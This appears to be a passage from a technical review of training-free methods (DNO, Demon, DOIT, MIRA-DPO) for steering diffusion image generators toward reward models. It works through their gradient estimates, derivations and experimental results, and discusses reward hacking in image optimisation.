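where $\Pi$ shuffles the entries at random, so that the test catches patterns anywhere in the vector, and $\gamma$ sets the strength.

DNO optimised brightness for images of black animals and darkness for images of white ones, over 1,000 random seeds. The penalty slowed the search slightly but kept the images much closer to their prompts, according to two models that rate how well an image matches a text. Reward hacking was milder with rewards trained on human preferences. When DNO raised the aesthetic rating, which comes from a model that predicts how attractive an image looks, the penalty stopped two other preference measures from falling.

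The penalty is still a loose substitute for a KL divergence. For ordinary-looking noise, both bounds equal 1 and the penalty is zero, but the noise can still produce a very unusual image. Suppose one noise vector in a million leads to a certain kind of image. A sampler that always returns that kind has a KL divergence of about 13.8 from the frozen model, which DPO's objective would penalise but DNO's may not. The penalty also does not prevent reward hacking with images that typical noise can produce.

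With the true gradient of the aesthetic predictor, DNO raised the average aesthetic rating of Stable Diffusion v1.5's images from 5.37 to 7.20 in three minutes per image. Best-of-N reached 6.53 in ten minutes per image.

### Estimating a gradient from ratings

For black-box rewards, Tang and colleagues compare three estimates. ZO-SGD, an existing method, treats the sampler and the reward as a single black box. It adds small random changes $\mu\xi_i$ to the noise, generates an image from each, and averages the changes, weighted by their effect on the reward:

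$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\big[r(M(z+\mu\xi_i)) - r(M(z))\big]\,\xi_i.$$

With so many dimensions, this estimate is poorly aligned with the true gradient. If the reward is roughly linear over small changes, the cosine of the angle between them is about $\sqrt{q/n}$, where $q$ is the number of trial images and $n$ is the number of dimensions. The experiment used 16 trial images and some 800,000 dimensions, so the cosine is about 0.004.

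Hybrid-1 estimates only the missing factor $\nabla_x r$. It adds random changes to the finished image, measures the reward of each altered copy, and passes the resulting estimate back through the sampler's exact derivative. On average, the estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed reward, which is the mean reward over random changes of size $\mu$. Smoothing makes file size usable as a reward, since the average over many slightly different images can change gradually even when each file size jumps. But the altered copies are grainy images that the frozen model would never generate, and a reward model may rate them unreliably.

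Hybrid-2 changes the noise instead, so that every trial image comes out of the frozen sampler. It then estimates a direction in image space:

$$\hat H = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\big[r(x_i)-r(x)\big]\,(x_i-x), \qquad x_i = M(z+\mu\xi_i).$$

The direction points towards trial images with a higher reward than the current image and away from those with a lower reward. The sampler's exact derivative converts this direction into a change to the noise.

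The paper describes $\hat H$ as approximately proportional to $\nabla_x r$, but to first order its average is $\mu^2 JJ^\top\nabla_x r$, which favours the changes that the sampler makes most readily. For small changes, the resulting move still increases the reward on average, but it generally isn't parallel to the true gradient. This may help, because it keeps the search to images the model can produce.

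The team tested ZO-SGD, Hybrid-1 and Hybrid-2 on JPEG file size and aesthetic rating, with the predictor's gradient hidden. To equalise the time per step, they gave the methods 16, 8 and 4 trial images respectively. Hybrid-2 was clearly the fastest on both rewards and reached the highest final scores. ZO-SGD was the slowest, and Hybrid-1 did badly on the aesthetic rating, as one would expect if the predictor cannot handle grainy images. Optimising with the true gradient still took substantially fewer steps than with any estimate. These runs left out the plausibility penalty, so they provide little evidence about reward hacking with black-box rewards. Both hybrids also need access to the generator's weights to compute derivatives, even though the weights stay fixed.

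### One denoising step with Demon

Demon, introduced by Yeh, Lee and Chen (2024) in *Training-free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*, needs no derivatives. It chooses the noise separately at each step of a stochastic sampler instead of repeatedly revising all of it.

1. Draw $K$ independent noise vectors, usually 16, and take one trial step with each.
2. Finish every trial image with a deterministic sampler, which gives a clean preview, and obtain its reward $R_k$.
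3. Give each noise vector the weight $b_k = \tanh((R_k-\bar R)/s)$, where $\bar R$ is the mean reward and $s$ usually the standard deviation.
4. Add up the weighted vectors and rescale the sum to length $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of entries in each vector.
5. Repeat the step from the original noisy image with this combined noise.

Suppose four previews have rewards of 5.0, 5.4, 5.8 and 6.6. The mean is 5.7, the standard deviation is about 0.59, and the weights are −0.83, −0.47, 0.17 and 0.91. A negative weight reverses a noise vector that lowers the reward, which should raise the reward because the change in expected reward over a short step is approximately linear in the noise. Independent vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the weighted sum is about 1.33 times as long as ordinary noise, and rescaling corrects this. A plain average of the four would be only half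 the normal length, so the step would inject too little noise.

With $K=2$, the two weights are equal and opposite whatever the size of the reward difference. After rescaling, the combined noise points along the winner's noise minus the loser's, so the only reward information the step uses is which sample won. This is close to a preference pair, but without a logistic loss or β.

The proof that Demon improves the reward assumes that numerical error is negligible and that a preview's reward exactly equals the expected reward of the unfinished image. In practice, previews only approximate that expected reward. Yeh and colleagues compared them with averages over 200 random completions and found that the error had a standard deviation of 0.08 late in sampling and 0.40 near the start, where the choice of noise can change the image most.

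A second version replaces tanh with weights proportional to $\exp(R_k/\tau)$. The formula resembles DPO's target, but the weights are used to average noise vectors and are not probabilities for choosing one, so $\tau$ is not β. A very large $\tau$ brings back ordinary sampling. A $\tau$ near zero keeps only the best noise at each step, which gave the highest rewards but the least control over drift.

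### Aesthetic results and reward hacking

The results below are for Stable Diffusion v1.4 with prompts naming animals. Demon's query counts are the number of candidates multiplied by the number of steps. The true counts are slightly lower because the sampler stops drawing candidates near the end, when they all look alike.

| Method | Reward queries per image | Minutes | Aesthetic rating |
|---|---|---|---|
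| Best-of-N | over 800 | over 10 | about 6.5 |
| Demon, 16 candidates, 16 steps | up to 256 | 5 | 6.72 |
| Demon, 16 candidates, 32 steps | up to 512 | 10 | 7.07 |
| Demon, 16 candidates, 64 steps | up to 1,024 | 19 | 7.39 |
| Demon, 64 candidates, 64 steps | up to 4,096 | 79 | 8.57 |

The last row also injects more noise at each step, which on its own raised the result for 16 candidates and 64 steps to 7.55. The previews take up most of the running time. With a consistency model, a network that turns a noisy image into a clean one in a single evaluation, Demon reached 7.27 in five minutes.

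The fairest comparison between Demon and best-of-N gives both the same number of queries. With 1,440 queries per image on the larger SDXL model, Demon reached a median of 0.253 on PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between generated images. The best of 1,440 ordinary samples reached 0.243 and a single sample 0.222, so selection alone accounted for about two thirds of Demon's gain over a single sample.

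Raising a picture's aesthetic rating with Demon did not always make the picture better. ImageReward, a score that also takes the prompt into account, barely changed (−0.03, against 0.00 for the plain model). In a survey of 101 people, images optimised for the aesthetic rating matched their prompts less well than those optimised for other rewards. Images optimised for a combination of four rewards did clearly better than the plain model's on both preference and prompt match. Yeh and colleagues argue that Demon is more resistant to reward hacking because it avoids backpropagation. They compare it with DOODL, a gradient-based method under which ImageReward fell to −0.68. The two methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show whether backpropagation caused the drop.

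### Vision-language models and a person as judges

For the vision-language test, the team gave Gemini Flash 1.5 or GPT-4o a role, such as a teacher who wants an illustration for a lesson. The models judged more accurately when they chose between two images than when they picked the better 8 out of 16, so Demon sorted the 16 previews by pairwise comparison. It compared the images with a pivot, split them into better and worse, and split the larger group again. This found roughly the best eight in at most 32 comparisons. The noises behind those eight received a reward of +1 and the others −1. The team steered only the early part of a 128-step run, about 15 steps by their schedule, so one image could take nearly 500 comparisons.

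PickScore then estimated how likely a person was to choose the unguided image, the one guided by GPT-4o or the one guided by Gemini. Both guided images beat the unguided one in all four roles. For the researcher, GPT-4o's image received 69.4 per cent and the unguided image 9.3 per cent, but for the journalist all three were within two percentage points of each other. The test used only four prompts and an automatic evaluator, so it mainly shows that the procedure works with an API.

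In the human test, which was smaller still, one of the researchers tried to reproduce a reference photograph of a cat by choosing one of 16 previews in each of ten rounds. The chosen preview received +1 and the rest −1, which the adaptive scale turns into weights of about 1.00 and −0.25. Similarity to the photograph, measured by an image-recognition network, was 0.71 for the guided image and 0.62 for an unguided one. A patient user could get through the 160 previews this required.

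### How many calls a number or a vote saves

A rating with 100 distinguishable levels can carry up to 6.6 bits of information. A choice between two images carries at most one bit, and picking one image out of 16 carries at most four. Comparisons don't always need six or seven times as many calls, though, because the sampler may not use all the information in a rating. For example, splitting 16 previews into a better and a worse half takes 16 ratings. With comparisons, it takes at least 14 even with a perfect judge, because there are 12,870 possible splits. Demon's sorting uses up to 32 comparisons.

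Gradient estimates are affected even less, as long as the judge makes no mistakes. A method can compare the current image with slightly changed versions and weight each change by +1 or −1 instead of by the exact difference in reward. If the reward is linear over these changes, the ±1 weights require about 1.6 ($\pi/2$) times as many trials for an equally accurate direction.

Random errors raise the factor much more. If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and the differences in reward have a standard deviation of 1, the factor is about 6. At a standard deviation of 0.1 it is about 400, because each vote is close to a coin toss. Larger changes to the noise give clearer votes but make the linear approximation less accurate. A black box that returns an exact number, such as file size, avoids this problem. With people, choosing between votes and numerical ratings is harder, because the ratings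 may be noisy too.

### DOIT: a correction with a convergence guarantee

DNO and Demon search for a high reward and do not sample from DPO's target distribution. DOIT does aim at the target. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform*, use a classical result on how to alter a random process so that its endpoints follow a reweighted distribution. Define

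$$h(x_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{r(x_0)-r_{\max}}{\tau}\right)\Big|\,x_t\right],$$

the average over all the ways in which the frozen sampler could complete the noisy image $x_t$. Here $r_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the reward, and $\tau$ really does play the role of β. Adding $\nabla\log h$ to the score at every moment gives finished images distributed as the frozen model's distribution times $\exp(r/\tau)$.

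Computing this correction requires no gradient of the reward. From $x_t$, the method runs $M$ random completions and gives each one a weight $w_m$ proportional to $\exp(r/\tau)$, with the weights adding up to 1. Let $z_m$ be the first noise vector in completion $m$, $\mu_t$ the mean of the next sampling step and $\sigma_t$ its standard deviation. The estimate is then

$$\nabla\log h(x_t) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma_t}\left(\frac{\partial\mu_t}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m z_m,$$

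apart from a safeguard against division by numbers close to zero. The derivative involves only the frozen sampler. Demon's exponential version forms the same kind of weighted average, but stretches it to full length and uses it as the entire noise for the step. DOIT adds a smaller correction and still draws fresh noise, so it can preserve a distribution of outputs.

The guarantee bounds the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. With high probability, the distance between DOIT's output and the reweighted distribution of real data is at most a constant times

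$$\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{data}},P_\theta) + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\log(M/\delta)\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}}{M^{1/6}} + \varepsilon T}.$$

The first term reflects the frozen model's own errors. Only the second term matters for DPO's target, which starts from the frozen model. In that term, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, $\kappa$ depends on the noise schedule, $T$ is the length of the process and $\varepsilon$ bounds the error from taking finite steps. The theorem assumes that such an $\varepsilon$ exists, that the estimated score changes at a bounded rate everywhere, and that $M$ is large enough. It also assumes that the average of $\exp((r-r_{\max})/\tau)$ over the frozen model's outputs is at least $\rho$. When high rewards are rare, $\rho$ is tiny and few completions carry any weight, which is the main limitation stated in the paper. The bound also shrinks slowly.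 Ignoring logarithms, halving the part that depends on $M$ takes 4,096 times as many completions, though real errors may fall faster than the bound.

Full completions are slow, so the practical version takes one trial step and predicts the clean image from a score it has already computed. The theorem doesn't cover this shortcut. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the shortcut raised the mean aesthetic rating from 6.37 to 6.73 and took 1.7 seconds per image. Full completions reached 6.71 in 39.6 seconds, while plain sampling took 1.3 seconds. These times exclude reward evaluations, which could number 320 per image. Both versions in this test also multiplied the correction by six, so neither aimed at the exact target for the chosen $\tau$. Stronger settings made the images worse, and the mean rating fell to 4.44 with $\tau=0.2$ and a multiplier of 12.

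DOIT can also be combined with best-of-n selection. With DOIT, the ImageReward score for the best of four images rose from 0.70 to 0.88, close to the 0.90 for the best of eight without it. DOIT uses more reward queries for the same number of images, and this comparison does not control for that. *D-DOIT* (2026) extends the method to discrete diffusion models and applies it to DNA sequence design.

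Zhu and colleagues test only numerical rewards, but the same mathematics would allow votes. $h$ could be the probability that the finished image beats a fixed reference image, with each completion counted as 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. With a Bradley–Terry judge, the target distribution would be the frozen model's distribution multiplied by $\sigma(r-r_0)$, where $r_0$ is the reference image's reward. When $r_0$ is far above the other rewards, this factor is nearly proportional to $\exp(r)$, the factor in the target for β = 1. In the three-output example, a reference with a reward of 5 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, which match the target to two decimals. But only 1.4 per cent of the frozen model's outputs would win, so most votes would contribute nothing to the estimate.

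## MIRA-DPO applies the preference loss to the noise

DNO and Demon use ratings or votes to adjust the noise, but neither uses DPO's loss. MIRA-DPO uses that loss to optimise the noise of a frozen image generator instead of its weights. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces it as an extension of the MIRA method, which handles differentiable rewards. Both methods depend on the same estimate of how far the images have drifted, so this section explains MIRA first.

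### MIRA's penalty on drift

Tang and colleagues had already linked reward hacking in noise optimisation to drift, which DNO tries to prevent by checking that the noise still looks Gaussian. Zhai and colleagues argue that no such check on the noise is enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. In their example, DNO's image for the prompt "generate an image of a fly" has a high aesthetic rating but shows no fly. MIRA therefore penalises changes in the images themselves and minimises

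$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MIRA}}(z) = -r(x_0) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_0\mid z)\,\|\,p(x_0\mid z_0)\big).$$

Here $p(x_0\mid z)$ is the distribution of images that a stochastic sampler produces when it starts from noise $z$ and adds fresh noise at each later step. The search begins from random noise $z_0$.

The formula resembles DPO's objective, but its reference is narrower. MIRA measures the distance from the images that one starting noise leads to, rather than from everything the frozen model might produce for the prompt, as DPO does. MIRA would therefore penalise replacing $z_0$ with another random noise as drift, even though the new image would be just as ordinary.

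A toy model in the paper's appendix gives a sense of the size of this effect. The "image" is a single number, and each of $T$ sampling steps multiplies it by $\theta$ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The KL divergence is then

$$\frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)}\,(z-z_0)^2.$$

For $\theta=2$, $T=3$ and $\sigma=1$, the divergence is about 1.52 times the squared change in the noise. Two independent draws of standard Gaussian noise have an average squared distance of 2, so the average divergence between them is about 3.05, even though both are ordinary inputs for the frozen model.

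The toy model shows that no single limit on the noise works for every model, because the factor in front of $(z-z_0)^2$ grows with $\theta$. This is weaker than the claim Zhai and colleagues use it to support, that closeness in noise does not imply closeness in images. For any given model the factor is fixed, so keeping the noise close to $z_0$ keeps the divergence small. The argument is also about limits on the size of a noise change, whereas DNO's penalty depends on the statistics of the noise and lets it move a long way.

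### From the KL divergence to scores

The KL divergence between two distributions of images is too hard to compute, so MIRA replaces it in three steps. It first compares whole sampling paths instead of finished images. Discarding the intermediate images cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence between paths is an upper bound on the divergence between finished images.

MIRA-DPO then writes the probability of a path as a product of Gaussian steps. The sampler computes a mean $\mu_t$ from the current noisy image and adds noise, $x_t = \mu_t + \sigma_t\epsilon_t$, so the log-probability of a step is $-\|x_t-\mu_t\|^2/(2\sigma_t^2)$ plus a constant.

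Finally, it replaces $(x_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t^2$ by the size of the score $s$, which gives

$$D(z) = S_0 - S(z), \qquad S(z) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sigma_t^2\,\|s(x_t\mid z)\|^2,$$

where $S_0$ is the corresponding sum for $z_0$. The loss in practice is $-r(x_0)+\beta D(z)$. Zhai and colleagues call $D$ an upper-bound surrogate, though they leave a formal analysis of its tightness to future work.

In the KL divergence, both log-probabilities refer to the same paths, those produced from $z$. MIRA's pseudocode instead computes $S_0$ once, by running the sampler from $z_0$ before the search starts. $S_0$ is therefore a constant, and the gradient of $\beta D$ is $-\beta\nabla S(z)$ whatever $z_0$ was, so the penalty does not pull the search back towards the starting noise.

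$D$ can also be negative, unlike a KL divergence. The paper attributes small negative values in its plots to sampling variance. But the loss keeps falling as $S$ rises above $S_0$, so the penalty is not smallest at zero drift.

### The algorithm step by step

MIRA-DPO optimises two noises at once and needs the reward only to decide which image is better.

1. Draw two random noises, $z_0^{(1)}$ and $z_0^{(2)}$. Keep these as references and make a working copy of each.
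2. Run the frozen sampler from both working copies, with the same prompt, to get two images.
3. Compare the rewards of the two images. The image with the higher reward becomes the winner, and its noise becomes $z^w$. The other noise becomes $z^l$. Each keeps its own reference noise.
4. Compute the loss $-\log\sigma\big(\beta D(z^w)-\beta D(z^l)\big)$.
5. Move $z^w$ and $z^l$ one gradient step each, in the directions that reduce the loss.
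6. Repeat from step 2, 50 times in the experiments, and return the noise of the last winner.

The labels can change between iterations because step 3 compares the new images each time. The size of the difference in reward plays no part, so a person or a vision-language model could supply the label just as well as a file-size measurement. The sampler still has to be differentiable, and the user still needs the generator's weights to compute the gradient. Each MIRA-DPO update requires two full passes through all the denoising steps, compared with the one that *NoiseTilt* (2026) reports for each DNO update.

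### How Zhai and colleagues derive the loss

The derivation follows DPO's own. It starts from MIRA's objective, treats the reward as an average over a reward $R$ for whole paths, and looks for the noise $z^*$ that is optimal. By the argument that gives DPO's target distribution, the optimum satisfies

$$p(x_{0:T}\mid z^*) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(x_{0:T}\mid z_0)\,e^{R(x_{0:T})/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and averaging over the paths that lead to a given image gives

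$$r(x_0) = \beta\log Z + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x_{0:T}\mid z^*)}{p(x_{0:T}\mid z_0)}\right].$$

The derivation then replaces $z^*$ with the current noise, as DPO replaces the target with the model in training. It puts the resulting implicit rewards for the winner and the loser into the Bradley–Terry model and drops $\beta\log Z$ from both. Finally, it moves the averages inside the logarithm of the logistic function, which turns each implicit reward into a KL divergence between paths, for which the algorithm uses $D$.

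### Checking the derivation

The paper does not include the checks below. Zhai and colleagues posted it in October 2025, and its submission history lists no later version. There also appears to be no published review that addresses them.

The optimum requires a noise $z^*$ whose images follow the reweighted distribution, but usually no such noise exists. In the toy model, every starting noise gives images with a variance of 21, and changing the noise only shifts their mean. If the reward is $-x_0^2$ and β is 1, the target has a variance of about 0.49, which no starting noise can produce. A linear reward only shifts the mean of the finished image, so a suitable noise exists in that case, but this is not guaranteed for a neural network with an aesthetic reward. DPO has a milder version of this problem, because a large network with adjustable weights can represent many more distributions than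 a single noise vector can.

The experiments make the problem worse by optimising the noise at every step, as DNO does. With all the noise fixed, the sampler produces one image, so each distribution in the loss is a single point. The KL divergence between two different points is infinite, however similar the images look. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) instead reweights the noise distribution. Many noise samples, and so many images, keep some probability, so the divergence can be finite.

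The term $\beta\log Z$ should not cancel either. In DPO, the winner and the loser share a prompt and a reference model, so they share $Z$. In MIRA-DPO, each has its own reference noise, and $Z$ is an average over the images from that noise. When all the noise is fixed, the average covers only the starting image, and $\beta\log Z$ equals that image's reward. Cancelling the two terms then discards the difference in reward between the starting images, which is what the first label indicates.

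Even if all this were repaired and the algorithm could compute the exact KL divergence for a stochastic sampler, the working noises would not move. A divergence is smallest when two distributions coincide, and both working noises start equal to their references, so both divergences and their gradients are zero. In the toy model, the divergence is $1.52\,(z-z_0)^2$, which has a slope of zero at $z_0$. The loss would stay at $\log 2\approx 0.69$ for all 50 iterations. The movement in practice comes from the difference between $D$ and the divergence it stands for.

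The final step of the derivation also appears to apply Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction. It claims that the loss, an average of $-\log\sigma$ values, is at most $-\log\sigma$ of the average. But $-\log\sigma$ is convex, so the loss is at least that value. For example, if the argument of $\sigma$ is 2 or −2 with equal probability, the loss is about 1.13, while $-\log\sigma(0)$ is 0.69. The algorithm therefore minimises a lower bound, which does not guarantee that the loss falls. Diffusion-DPO uses the inequality in the valid direction.

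One part of the problem has a simple exact answer. If only the starting noise is optimised, the two path distributions differ only in their first step, because every later step depends only on the current noisy image. The divergence between them is

$$\frac{\|\mu(z)-\mu(z_0)\|^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the first step and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Computing this takes one extra evaluation of the network at $z_0$. In the toy model, it equals 2 times the squared change in noise, slightly above the 1.52 for finished images, as an upper bound should be. MIRA could use this formula as its penalty, but MIRA-DPO could not get started with it, since its gradient at $z_0$ is also zero.

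### What moves the noise

In MIRA, the reward's gradient shows which way to change the noise. MIRA-DPO has no such gradient, and the label says only which noise gets which treatment. With $u=\beta D(z^w)-\beta D(z^l)$, and $S_0$ constant as in MIRA's pseudocode, the gradients are

$$\nabla_{z^w}\mathcal{L} = \beta\,(1-\sigma(u))\,\nabla S(z^w), \qquad \nabla_{z^l}\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,(1-\sigma(u))\,\nabla S(z^l).$$

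A gradient step therefore lowers $S$ for the winner and raises it for the loser. Lowering $S$ raises $D$, the measure of drift, so for the winner, MIRA-DPO increases the quantity that MIRA penalises. The paper nevertheless describes MIRA-DPO as constraining drift. The gradient does not depend on why the winner was preferred, so two judges who prefer the same image for opposite reasons would cause the same update.

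What the update does to a picture depends on what $s$ is. The paper's appendix approximates it by $-(x_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t^2$, which equals $-\epsilon_t/\sigma_t$. Substituting this gives

$$S(z)=\sum_t\|\epsilon_t\|^2,$$

the squared length of the noise that the sampler injects. If the later noise is random, its expected length is the same for every $z$, and the surrogate is zero on average. In the toy model, it would register no drift at all where the true divergence is 1.52 times the squared change. If the algorithm optimises all the noise, as in the experiments, MIRA's penalty lengthens the noise vectors, while MIRA-DPO shortens the winner's and lengthens the loser's. With a learning rate of 0.01 and β = 1, a plain gradient step would first shrink every entry of the winner's noise by 1 per cent.

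MIRA's penalty might still be useful on this reading. DNO's growing drift in the paper's plots would mean that its noise is getting shorter, and a term that opposes this could prevent some of the damage. But this term would be a penalty on the noise, the kind the paper calls fundamentally insufficient.

Shorter noise vectors are a concern for MIRA-DPO when the reward favours small JPEG files. A stochastic sampler that injects too little noise tends to produce smoother images with less fine detail, and smooth images compress well. The first winner becomes smoother, so it keeps winning and becomes smoother still. The file could shrink even if the preference label carried no information about file size.

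The code might instead use the score that the network estimates. That score is proportional to the predicted noise, as *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) also notes, so $S$ would measure the length of that prediction. Its gradient does depend on the image, but it is hard to say which way it pushes the image. Shortening the actual noise lowers $S$ and makes the image smoother. Adding fine texture can also lower $S$, because texture is hard to separate from noise and the network may then predict a shorter noise vector. In the toy model, this version of the surrogate is proportional to $z_0^2-z^2$, so it shows no drift at $z=-z_0$, even though the average image has moved to the opposite side of zero.

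The pseudocode calls a loss function without showing how it obtains the scores, and no public code seems to be available. The function probably also rescales the surrogate. With 100 sampling steps, Stable Diffusion v1.5 uses about 1.6 million noise values, so a 1 per cent change in the length of the noise vector alters the sum of squares by tens of thousands. Without rescaling, the weight $1-\sigma(u)$ would fall to almost zero after one step, but the published images keep changing well after that.

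### A loss that points towards the winner

The preference loss can work on noise if it compares distributions over noise. Suppose that the starting noise comes from a Gaussian with mean $m$, where the frozen model's usual Gaussian has mean 0, and that a deterministic sampler turns it into an image. For two noises drawn from the usual Gaussian and compared by a judge, the log-ratios in DPO's loss are exact, and the loss becomes

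$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,m\cdot(z^w-z^l)\big).$$

Zhai and colleagues' paper does not include this calculation. The first gradient step moves $m$ from 0 in the direction of the winner's noise minus the loser's, which is also the direction Demon takes with two candidates. The label now determines the direction, and $\log Z$ cancels because both noises have the same reference. The KL divergence between the two Gaussians is $\|m\|^2/2$, and the KL divergence between the resulting image distributions is at most this large.

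A shifted Gaussian still only approximates the target, and one comparison gives little information about where to shift it. The starting noise of Stable Diffusion v1.5 has about 16,000 entries. If the reward is roughly linear in the noise and the judge makes no mistakes, the direction from a single pair has a cosine similarity of about 0.006 with the best direction. Averaging the directions from about 260 pairs would raise this to 0.1. MIRA-DPO can work without many pairs only because it gets its direction from the surrogate rather than the comparisons.

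### Results with differentiable rewards

Nearly all the experiments test MIRA, which uses the reward's gradient. The main experiments use 45 prompts, each naming an animal, and run 50 iterations per image on Stable Diffusion v1.5. GPT-4o compared MIRA's image with another method's for each prompt. The table gives the average rewards and the percentage of comparisons that MIRA won.

| Method | Aesthetic rating | MIRA's wins | Brightness | MIRA's wins | Darkness | MIRA's wins |
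|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, one sample | 5.37 | 60.0 | −0.12 | 91.1 | 0.09 | 88.9 |
| Best of 50 | 6.11 | 62.0 | 0.11 | 86.7 | 0.35 | 90.3 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.93 | 62.2 | 0.49 | 91.1 | 0.16 | 93.3 |
| DNO | 9.04 | 80.0 | 0.95 | 77.8 | 1.04 | 64.4 |
| MIRA | 5.65 | – | 0.81 | – | 0.89 | – |

The paper instructs GPT-4o to pick the image that maximises the reward without compromising the match to the prompt. It is also told, with lower priority, to favour balanced, soft lighting and realistic textures, and to avoid images that are too vibrant, saturated or sharpened, or completely black or white. The paper finds these faults in DNO's images, so the judge is suitable for detecting reward hacking, but the wins it awards measure agreement with a detailed list of tastes as well as general preference. The appendix mentions randomising the order of the images for the human study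 but not for GPT-4o.

People also preferred MIRA. In a study with 100 volunteers and up to 50 images, MIRA's aesthetic images for the animal prompts won 80.3 per cent of comparisons with DNO's, with undecided answers counted as half a win. The volunteers were asked to weigh beauty against faithfulness to the prompt as they saw fit. MIRA won 55.8 per cent against DNO on the larger SDXL model, with more complex prompts and HPSv2, a reward model trained on human preferences. Because the model, the prompts and the reward all changed, the reason for the smaller lead is unclear. On SDXL-Turbo, a fast version that can generate an image in one step, MIRA won 63.4 per cent against ReNO, another noise optimiser.

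To measure drift independently of the surrogate, Zhai and colleagues used CMMD, a distance between two sets of images. They compared each method's output with 900 images from the frozen model, 20 for each prompt. The distance was 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for DNO, which supports the claim that MIRA stays closer to the frozen model. MIRA's surrogate value is also lower, near zero, but this is weaker evidence because MIRA optimises the surrogate directly.

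It is unclear whether MIRA prevents reward hacking or simply optimises less. It raised the aesthetic rating by 0.28, compared with 3.68 for DNO, so its smaller drift came with less than a tenth of the gain. A fair test would stop DNO when it reaches MIRA's rating and then compare the images. Later work on fine-tuning routinely makes this kind of comparison. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trains every method to an aesthetic rating of about 6.0 before measuring anything else, and *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) compares drift and diversity at equal reward, because reward hacking gets worse as optimisation continues. The second paper also warns that preference scores cannot detect a model that generates nearly the same image from every seed.

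*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect the gap to narrow at equal rewards. In its training runs, a KL penalty mainly slowed the process, and models with and without the penalty showed similar reward hacking once they reached similar rewards. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* claims to prove that reward hacking is inevitable and examines the limits of KL penalties.

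The brightness and darkness tests are stronger evidence for MIRA. It achieved 87 per cent of DNO's gain in brightness and 84 per cent of its gain in darkness, and GPT-4o still usually preferred MIRA's images. In the paper's illustrations, DNO produces an almost entirely black picture that omits the white cat the prompt asked for, while MIRA keeps the cat. The instructions against completely black or white images favour MIRA here, but a viewer who wanted the cat would presumably prefer MIRA's image too.

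Noise optimisation is most useful for these two rewards. Very bright or dark pictures are rare among ordinary samples, so the best of 50 scores far below MIRA. On the aesthetic rating, HPSv2 and PickScore, good images are common enough that the best of 50 gets a higher reward than MIRA.

Zhai and colleagues also varied the number of sampling steps. DNO's aesthetic rating rose strongly with more steps, whereas MIRA's fell slightly. They interpret DNO's rise as a sign of reward hacking, but more steps also give DNO more noise vectors to optimise, so genuine improvement could produce the same rise.

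Finally, they compared MIRA with sampling methods given equal running time. On the aesthetic reward, MIRA won on 17 of 45 prompts (37.8 per cent) against DAS, which keeps several partly finished images and resamples them according to reward. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in seven. Against best-of-50, CoDe and FK Steering, MIRA won between 53 and 58 per cent of aesthetic comparisons, which is even closer to an even split. On brightness and darkness, it won at least 73 per cent of comparisons against each of the four methods. It also needed 9 GB of graphics memory, while every competitor except best-of-50 needed over 20 GB.

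### Penalties on the noise can also work

*Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports that a better noise penalty helps considerably, which would be unexpected if such penalties were fundamentally insufficient. Its penalty keeps the moments of the noise and the strength of its spatial frequencies close to those of Gaussian noise. In a test that optimised the aesthetic rating on MIRA's set of animals, this penalty gave better results than DNO's at every iteration, both on that rating and on ImageReward and HPSv2, which were not optimised.

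In *What Is It Like to Be a Noise?*, Chang, Lascheit and colleagues (2026) take this approach further. They treat the values in one noise image as a sample from a distribution and estimate that distribution's KL divergence from a Gaussian. They do the same for pairs of neighbouring values to detect spatial patterns, and repeat both measurements on two smaller copies of the noise to detect larger patterns. The table shows their results for SDXL-Turbo, again with animal prompts and the aesthetic rating as the reward.

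| Penalty | Aesthetic rating | ImageReward | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 5.44 | 0.82 | 0.292 | 22.5 |
| None | 7.98 | −0.95 | 0.209 | 18.6 |
| Length of the noise (ReNO) | 6.63 | 0.19 | 0.250 | 19.8 |
| Chang and colleagues | 6.48 | 0.83 | 0.288 | 21.6 |

ReNO's penalty and the one from Chang and colleagues reach similar aesthetic ratings, so comparing them is close to a comparison at equal reward. ReNO's images lose most of their ImageReward score, while Chang and colleagues' images keep all of it and lose a little on PickScore. The aesthetic gain of 1.04 is also well above MIRA's 0.28, although the two experiments used different models.

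Much of the visible damage in noise optimisation seems to come from noise that the frozen model never saw in training. A good statistical check on the noise can prevent that, though no check can rule out every kind of drift.

### The JPEG experiment

Zhai and colleagues tested MIRA-DPO by using it, with β = 1, to make images that compress to small JPEG files. They show results for only two prompts, a blue pig and a yellow rabbit. Over 50 iterations, DNO's images become nearly blank, while MIRA-DPO's become simpler but still show recognisable animals.

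The paper concludes from this that the penalty on drift is crucial for handling black-box rewards. But it gives no file sizes for either method, and its table of average rewards has no column for JPEG compression. Without those figures, the two series of pictures cannot show whether MIRA-DPO compressed the images as much as DNO did at an earlier iteration, when DNO's animals were still recognisable. The paper also reports no win rates for MIRA-DPO, so its comparison with Diffusion-DPO covers only the version of MIRA that uses gradients.

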